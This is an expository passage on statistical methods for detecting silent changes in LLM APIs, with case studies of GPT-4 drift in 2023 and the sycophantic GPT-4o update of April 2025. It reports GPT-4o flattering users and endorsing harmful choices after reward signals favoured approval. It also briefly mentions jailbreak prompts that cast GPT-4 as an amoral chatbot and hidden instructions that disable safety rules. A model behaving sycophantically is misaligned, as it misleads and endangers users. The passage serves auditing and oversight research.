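$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb E\,k(y,y')+\mathbb E\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(y,z).$$

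The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sources. If the sources are the same, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

Gao and colleagues obtained their best results with a kernel related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers match:

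$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and padding extends shorter answers to $L$. Dividing the count by $L$ gives the share of matching positions, which rescales the distance without changing the test's outcome.

With $N$ answers from each source, the estimate leaves out the comparison of each answer with itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)\Big]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,z_j).$$

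Take one prompt and answers of three tokens. The reference model gives ABC and ABD, and the service gives AEC and FEC. The two reference answers match in two of three positions, so their similarity is 2/3, and so is that of the two service answers. Between the sources there are four pairs:

- ABC and AEC: 2/3
- ABC and FEC: 1/3
- ABD and AEC: 1/3
- ABD and FEC: 0

Their average is 1/3, and the estimate is 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. When there are several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt and then averages the results over the prompts.

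An alternative kernel that counts only identical answers can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but two 50-token answers are rarely identical, so a small sample contains almost no matches. Another kernel compares all the substrings of two answers and is very slow. The Hamming kernel is fast and keeps most of its power on longer answers, but it compares each position separately, so it cannot detect every difference. For example, if one model answers AB or CD with equal probability and another answers AD or CB with equal probability, both have the same mix of tokens at each position, so the distance between them is zero even though they never give the same answer.

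The position-by-position comparison can also exaggerate trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a service that left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every character by one place, and the test reported a difference in every trial. After they put the space back, the test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

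### From a distance to a p-value

Two samples from the same model rarely give an estimated distance of exactly zero, so the tester has to know how large a distance chance alone produces. A permutation test estimates this by mixing the answers from both sources, dividing them at random into two new groups, and recalculating the distance. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random divisions with a distance at least as large as the original one. If the sources are the same, the original division is equivalent to a random one, so its distance should not be unusually large.

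The four answers in the example can form two pairs in only three ways. The original division gives a distance of 2/3, and the other two each give −1/3 (estimates below zero can occur because the formula leaves out self-comparisons). Although the original distance is the largest of the three, the p-value is 1/3, the lowest that four answers can give. With ten answers from each source, there are 92,378 ways to divide them into two groups of ten, so a p-value far below 0.01 becomes possible.

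Gao and colleagues could run the reference model as often as they liked, so for their main results they drew 1,000 pairs of samples from that model alone and recorded the distance between the two samples in each pair. This method is more direct than the permutation test, which gave the same trends. The permutation test also works when the reference is a limited set of old answers from a service.

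### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power by comparing models they had changed in known ways with the originals. Each prompt asked the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Each test used 25 prompts and 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt. Each answer had at most 50 tokens.

Some of the changed models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits than the original 32. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text later. The median power across these changes was 77.4% at the 5% significance level, but power varied widely between models. The table shows how often the test detected each change and how often it raised a false alarm when it compared a model with itself.

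| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 with 8-bit weights, the test's detection rate equaled its false-alarm rate, so it was useless there. It was also weak at detecting fp16, a common 16-bit format for weights, and its power rose only slowly with more data. Some other tests did worse in most comparisons but detected fp16 every time once they had enough answers.

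Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The team trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate, which keeps each adjustment of the weights small. After one pass through the examples, or 42 adjustments, the test detected the change more than half the time. This held even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Someone monitoring a service therefore doesn't have to guess which subject the provider trained on, at least when the training adjusts all the weights.

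Replacing one model with another was the easiest change to detect. The test distinguished every pair of the 13 models in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family, such as Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, which it distinguished in about three-quarters of trials.

### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues tested endpoints for four models, the versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They accepted both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights as legitimate. They repeated each test on ten samples and counted a failure only if the endpoint's answers differed from those of both versions at the 1% level in at least half of the samples, so a failure by chance was very unlikely.

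The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the team did not share its results with any audited company before publication.

An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. At the most expensive endpoint, the Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14, a set of programming tasks $0.83 and a set of general instructions $0.93. At the cheapest, all three together cost less than two cents.

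A pass was weaker evidence than a failure. Many services return text without marking token boundaries, so the team had to compare answers character by character, which makes the test less likely to detect a difference. Together AI had said publicly that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed. Fireworks' endpoint for Llama-3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia prompts but failed on both programming tasks and general instructions, so testing only with encyclopedia passages would have missed the difference.

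An endpoint can also fail the test while serving the published model if its chat template differs from the reference model's. Software uses this template to add text around a question before the model receives it, and a different template changes the answers. The standard Llama-3.1 template included the current date, but the services' token counts showed that they were not using that template. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the reference model with the older Llama-3 template.

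### A different model is not always a worse one

Like other distributional tests, this one would flag a provider that had improved the model as readily as one that had damaged it, because it doesn't measure quality.

Some of the distances were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, about as far as Llama-3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Gao and colleagues print three answers from each source to a prompt about a book of interviews with horror-film makers. All three from Perplexity name the same publisher and year, while the reference model's answers vary. A lower sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, would produce this pattern, although the team requested the same temperature from every service. This would be a fault for a customer who wants varied stories, but one who wants consistent summaries might prefer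 it.

The programming tasks allowed a direct comparison between distance and quality, because code can be checked by running it. Across pairs of sources, the distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap ($R^2=0.392$). Some pairs had a large distance and almost no gap. In one such pair, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B wrote incorrect code and a 4-bit copy of the same model wrote nonsense. Their outputs differed, but their accuracy was similar because both solved fewer than 10% of the tasks.

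A tester who cares only about accuracy can choose a kernel that records whether each answer passes the check. The discrepancy then measures a difference in pass rates, and the distributional test becomes a form of evaluator-based monitoring. The test can no longer detect changes that don't affect the pass rate, and it works only where such a check exists.

### Cheaper tests and what they need

A customer can audit an endpoint once for under a dollar, but auditing it every hour for a year multiplies that cost by 8,760. Much of the later work has therefore tried to get more information from each request.

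*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares simple features of the text instead of tokens. The researchers asked models for thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare each feature, such as word count, emotional tone or the share of long words. Several features clearly separated five older OpenAI models from one another, while others, such as the readability score, sometimes did not. The method needs only the output text, and a developer can see at once what has changed, such as longer answers. But it uses a lot of text, with 8,800 to 22,000 items per sample in the main comparisons, and telling whole models apart is easier than detecting quantization.

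A monitor may also collect its sample while a provider is switching customers to a new model. To simulate this, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from an old model and its successor. They used samples of 22,000 texts and measured each text's perplexity, which is how predictable the text is to a language model. The test detected a rise of four or five percentage points in the new model's share but missed a rise of one point.

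The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but the tester must be able to run the reference model. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers with the reference model, then scores all 101 answers by how unusual they are. To score an answer, the tester looks up each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of each rank and averages the results. If the ranks are 1, 1 and 4, the score is $(0+0+\ln 4)/3\approx0.46$. The result for the prompt is the share of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties split at random.

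Like WATCH's p-values, these shares are evenly spread between 0 and 1 if the service runs the reference model. If the service's answers are unusual for that model, too many shares are close to 1. A standard test can detect this imbalance across 100 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that tries to avoid detection by sending only part of the traffic to a cheaper model, or by recognising the audit and answering it with the real one. To make the audit harder to recognise, their test uses prompts from real conversations. They averaged statistical power over every share of diverted traffic from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit Mistral, the average was 0.59 with the rank-based test and 0.50 with the maximum mean discrepancy, at 100 requests each. For Gemma, it was 0.39 and 0.21. Both tests failed on the 8-bit versions, with averages below 0.1. Hidden instructions that switched off a model's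 safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test averaged at least 0.85 for all of them.

### Log-probability tracking

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These numbers contain much more information than the output token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x" and request a single token.

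The log-probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the service processes each request together with others and on different machines. The method therefore averages them over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ in the reference period and $\bar b_i$ the recent average, the test statistic for $n$ tokens is

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\bar a_i-\bar b_i|.$$

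Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 and now have −0.6, −1.4 and −3.2. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so $S$ is 0.2. A permutation test shows whether that is larger than the usual variation.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods on 290 altered copies of five small models. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' maximum mean discrepancy test. Log-probability tracking could detect a change when about 0.1% of a model's weights were removed, while the maximum mean discrepancy test could detect one only when half were removed. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending the one-letter prompt every hour for a year costs $0.14, while sending Gao and colleagues'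 25 prompts as often costs $146.

The method depends on the provider's cooperation. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them. A provider could also easily recognise a one-letter prompt and answer it from an old copy of the model.

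The team monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To limit false alarms from the hourly checks, they raised an alarm only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold is strict, but its actual false-alarm rate is unknown because no provider confirmed or denied a change. Of the four companies the team contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details. One alarm seems to have come from a change in how the service displayed tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same.

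### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method for services that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are tied as the most likely. Before a model chooses a token, it gives each one a score $z_i$. At temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

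$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that two tokens are tied, each with a probability of 50%, and an update raises the score of one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 50.25%, a change too small to detect without a huge sample. At a temperature of 0.001, dividing by the temperature turns the 0.01 difference into 10, and the probability rises to 99.995%. A prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one. For an ordinary prompt with one clear favourite, a low temperature hides a small update, because the model picks the favourite every time both before and after it.

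Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round numbers, and slight variation between requests can decide a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This search found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The monitor stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs and requests three new answers to each per check. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on altered copies of nine models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method, a version of Gao and colleagues' test at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year, but that covers only one request an hour, compared with the monitor's 15.

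The team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms at least one of them, showing that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. The method doesn't work if a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

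| Method | What the tester needs | Data or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | output text and reference answers | 250 answers, under $1 per audit |
| Text features | output text and reference texts | thousands of texts per sample |
| Rank-based test | output text and a local copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities from the service | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
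| Border inputs | output text at temperature zero | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour |

A company whose support assistant uses a closed model can't run the rank-based test. Border inputs seem a good first choice if the service doesn't return log-probabilities. Because that test is so sensitive, an alarm is best treated as a reason to score some answers.

### Live text, where the prompts change

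A probe set does not show what customers are asking, so a team has to test live questions to detect input shift. Because almost every live question is new, the team cannot compare answers to the same prompt.

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, had offered its customers for 18 months. A language model turns each text into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings from the reference period into a fixed number of clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats these steps until the centres settle. The monitor assigns each later text to the nearest centre and compares the share of texts in each cluster with the share in the reference period.

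For the comparison, Fiddler uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the old and new shares of cluster $i$, and $m_i$ is the average of the two, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

Suppose 80% of the support assistant's questions fall in a billing cluster and 20% in a refund cluster, and the shares then change to 50% each. The divergence is about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Unlike the population stability index, it stays finite when a cluster is empty in one period. But neither measure has a built-in false-alarm rate, so the user must choose a limit.

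In experiments with three collections of text, using more clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gain was small beyond six to ten clusters. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method that represents single words, consistently performed poorly, while those from newer language models generally performed well.

Gupta and colleagues describe monitoring the search bar of a customer's online design platform. They built the clusters from 500,000 searches and then monitored 1.3 million more over two and a half months. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English searches. Engineers traced the increase to a change in the software that processed these searches.

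This example shows how clusters help with diagnosis, since an analyst can read a few texts from the cluster that grew. But it comes from a vendor describing its own product, and the vendor doesn't report how many false alarms or missed changes there were. The method can't detect a change within a cluster. If refund questions become angrier but still fall into the refund cluster, each cluster's share of the texts stays the same.

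An even simpler monitor would track only the average embedding, but it would miss shifts that leave the average unchanged. For example, if texts were points on a line, five reference texts at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and five recent ones at 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 would both average 3, although the recent texts have gathered into groups. *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, 2026) tested a method that measures such groupings. It connects points within a set distance of each other, gradually raises that distance, and records the values at which separate groups join. In the example, the reference texts join at distances of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the recent ones at 0, 0, 2 and 2.

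When Yang rearranged embeddings without moving their average, the new method reached an AUROC of 0.858. The best of six conventional methods, maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel suited to embeddings, reached 0.782. But the conventional methods were better at detecting a changed mix of subtopics, which is probably the more familiar kind of shift for a support assistant. No method was more than moderately good at detecting a change in writing style. The new method takes less than 50 milliseconds per batch of texts, so a team could easily run it alongside a conventional one, with a Bonferroni correction for the two tests.

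## Scoring GPT-4 on fixed questions in March and June 2023

If a program can score the answers to a probe set, a tester can track quality directly. The best-known study of this kind appeared in July 2023, when many users believed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had gotten worse since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered these versions as dated snapshots, so the team knew the models had changed and wanted to find out how.

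Most of the attention went to a test in which GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. It answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes headlines about whether ChatGPT was "getting dumber". Later versions of the study report accuracies of 84.0% and 51.1% because the team changed the questions.

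### Eight probe sets and their scorers

The first version covered prime numbers, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles. A revision in August 2023 added four tasks and enlarged the prime number test. The table gives the results in the latest version.

| Probe set | What the percentage counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers, prime or not | correct answers | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
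| 500 counts of "happy" numbers | exactly correct counts | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| 100 sensitive questions | direct answers | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| 1,506 opinion survey questions | replies that choose an option | 97.6 → 22.1 | 94.3 → 96.7 |
| 50 programming problems | code accepted as delivered | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | exact matches with the right answer | 1.2 → 37.8 | 22.8 → 14.0 |
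| US medical licensing exam | correct answers | 86.6 → 82.1 | little change |
| 467 visual puzzles | exactly correct grids | 24.6 → 27.2 | 10.9 → 14.3 |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval.

Programs could score most of the tasks, but the team labelled the replies to the sensitive questions by hand, because a program can't easily tell a direct answer from a refusal. Answering a lower percentage of these questions is arguably better, since the models were not supposed to answer them. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When the team put the same questions inside a popular prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June.

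The two models often moved in opposite directions, so the table doesn't support a claim of general decline. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse.

### How often an unchanged model disagrees with itself

On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 answered almost everything in both months, but 27% of its opinions changed. Some would have changed without any update, because the model picks its words partly at random, so Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the update must account for most of the 27%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls these two figures the closest published counterpart of its null test, which compares a model with itself.

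These figures are for GPT-3.5 on a survey, and other tasks may be noisier. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, although its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. The update must have corrected some errors while introducing others, or replaced some wrong answers with different wrong ones. If every change was between right and wrong, about 8.4% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.9% from wrong to right. Some of these changes could be random, and only repeated runs of the same version on the exam would show how many.

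### A prime test that contained only primes

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) criticized two of the first version's results. They noticed that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes".

Suppose a model can't test for primes at all and says "prime" with probability $p$, whatever the number. If a share $\pi$ of the numbers is prime, its expected accuracy is

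$$\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p).$$

If all the test numbers are prime, $\pi=1$ and the accuracy is $p$. On this test, a model that switches from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite" falls from near 100% to near 0% accuracy without losing any skill. With equal numbers of primes and composites, the accuracy is 50% for any value of $p$.

To check whether this had happened, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of the numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and were guessing.

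Narayanan and Kapoor also read the models' reasoning. For 19,997, the March version listed every prime it needed to test as a divisor, up to 139, then stated that none worked, without doing any division. The answer happened to be right. Chen and colleagues present the same reply as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the line between carrying out the procedure and only appearing to is unclear, for instance when a model goes through the divisors one by one but never gives a remainder.

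Chen and colleagues' revised test includes composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. But simple rules could produce almost the same scores. The table is based on the assumptions that half of the 1,000 numbers are prime and that the composites were drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5.

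| Who or what answers | Accuracy on 500 primes | Accuracy on 1,000 mixed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: always say "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Rule: say "prime" unless the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| Rule: always say "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% |

This doesn't prove that the March version used the last digit, but Chen and colleagues report that it recognised multiples of 2 and 5. Relying on the last digit would also explain why it did so much worse on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, none of which had such a small factor. The larger test therefore gives little evidence that GPT-4 could ever test for primality by division. A monitor that recorded the share of "yes" answers alongside accuracy would have immediately shown the change in how the model answered.

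### Code that failed because of its wrapping

The second disputed result concerned programming. The prompt asked for "the code only", and the team sent each reply unaltered to LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. The June version of GPT-4 put three backquotes before and after its code, which chat windows use to format code. These marks are an error in a Python file, so LeetCode rejected the whole reply. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be helpful and had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

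Later versions of the study add this check. The team removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the rest again:

| Version | Accepted as delivered | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

For GPT-4, a fall of 42 points becomes a rise of 18. The rise is less certain than the fall. It means that GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems instead of 26, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The formatting failure was still real, because most of the code would have stopped working for a company whose software runs it directly, though someone reading the same reply in a chat window would probably have been pleased with it.

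Strict scoring can also understate an old version's ability. On the Wikipedia questions, the models ran through LangChain, a software package that requires replies in a set format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, but the March version had often broken the format, which made LangChain return an error message. In one example, the March version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats but got no credit. The rise therefore reflects better formatting as well as any improvement in finding answers.

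Chen and colleagues later added a test with a similar problem. To support their view that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, they asked it to answer "yes or no in squared brackets". Compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. They report that the June version used the brackets but capitalised "Yes". Two other declines are harder to attribute to the scoring. GPT-4 obeyed a request not to apologise or call itself an AI model in 74% of cases in March and 19% in June. Its compliance with writing constraints, such as using only words that end in "n", fell from 55% to 10%, although that test had just 20 prompts.

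### Behaviour and ability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point was that a model's behaviour can change while its ability stays the same. Behaviour is what a model does when it receives a particular prompt, and ability is what it can do when somebody prompts it well. If $S_m(q)$ is the score of version $m$ with prompt $q$, its ability can be written as the best score that any reasonable prompt obtains:

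$$A_m=\max_q S_m(q).$$

A score from one prompt is therefore only a lower limit on the model's ability, since a low score may just mean that the prompt no longer works.

The happy-number test illustrates this well. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and in March GPT-4 did, writing 2,164 characters per answer on average. In June it wrote 10, which is enough for a bare answer. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the reasons were "not clear". Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the instruction to reason:

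| GPT-4 | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without written steps, the June version did at least as well as the March version. With the instruction to write out steps, the March version could clearly count happy numbers, while the June version mostly answered "1", which was correct for about a third of the intervals. These scores show that the old prompt stopped producing written reasoning. A tester would have to get the June version to write out its steps, and find that it still failed, to show that GPT-4 had lost the ability to count happy numbers.

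Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model's abilities to be stable because it acquires them mainly in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens regularly, can bring out or suppress abilities. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden loss of ability, but it isn't a measurement. In an October 2023 talk, they said more carefully that there was no evidence of lost capability, though slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

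The two teams also disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the drift to worse instruction following. This is a change in behaviour under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, though it could equally count as the loss of a general skill. Both teams think such changes matter to anyone who builds a product on the model. A company with a working prompt has to find a new one when the model changes, and in 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months.

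### ChatGPT-5 under one API name, August and October 2025

The 2023 study compared two versions with different dates in their names. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a large change under a single name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". According to OpenAI's documentation, this name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model can change while a customer's code stays the same.

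The study measured how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns, starting from a fixed opening message. In one such message, the user believes that everyday noises answer their thoughts. A date-stamped version of GPT-5 then graded each reply. It counted four kinds of positive behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. It also rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

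Kirgis and colleagues ran their conversations in early October 2025. They compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had tested the model with the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. In August, negative behaviour was about ten times as strong as positive behaviour. In October, positive behaviour was stronger, by a difference of the same order of magnitude.

ChatGPT-4o, an older model, scored about the same both times it was tested through the API. A change in the grader or the simulated user is therefore an unlikely explanation, since either would probably have changed the older model's scores too.

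The size of the reversal is less certain. Only the opening messages were fixed, and each later message from the simulated user depended on the chatbot's previous reply, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. Kaplan notes that neither this study nor the 2023 one reports the smallest change it could detect. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, giving average scores of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative. These scores support the direction of the October result, but their ratio is only 2.6. For individual replies, the two assistants' combined positive and negative scores correlated at 0.52 with each other, and at 0.65 and 0.67 with GPT-5's.

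Kirgis and colleagues also had the assistants paste the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, even though OpenAI offered that API model for studying how ChatGPT behaves. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website showed more negative behaviour than the API. The website may add its own instructions or safety filters, or switch to another model, so a probe set sent through the API can miss a change that affects website users.

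## How evaluators missed flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which includes both unearned praise and agreement with whatever the user believes or plans to do. Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests, tried the model on some of its users and asked its own experts for their impressions, but only the experts noticed a problem.

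### The update and its withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and ended the next day. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT praised people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

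Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a detection delay of two or three days was long enough to affect a great many of them.

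The flattery came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and highly rated replies become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

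An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight $w$ in the total reward, the flattering reply wins when

$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w>0.8(1-w)+0.5w,$$

which means when $w$ is above one third. A change that raises the weight from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid reply ahead. So does a second change of the same size, if engineers test it separately. Combined, they raise the weight to 0.4, and training then favours flattery. In OpenAI's case, too, each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

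### What each evaluator measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations put fixed sets of prompts to a new model and score the replies for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. For this update, the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked flattery, although OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, discourage it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, not people making ordinary requests, such as for an opinion on a business plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for flattery in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

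The A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for this stage. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. If people tend to reward flattery and the candidates differ in how much they flatter, choosing the most popular one will tend to favor flattery, even though nobody intends it.

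OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them, so a good rating in the test was weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. Testing on more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. A longer test might have helped, because praise that is pleasant in one reply can become tiresome or harmful after a week. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

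The complaints after the release came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the company's most vocal users, so they do not prove that the A/B test misjudged the average user. Most people may still have preferred HH. Individual reports also conflict. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who look for flattery by comparing releases, checking answers against books or posing as a second person, and one of them remembered an April release of GPT-4o as objective. The better reason to call the update a failure is that it broke OpenAI's own guidelines, which a test of user preference can't check.

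The last evaluators were experienced staff who talk with each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the A/B results were good, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode (Willison, 2025).

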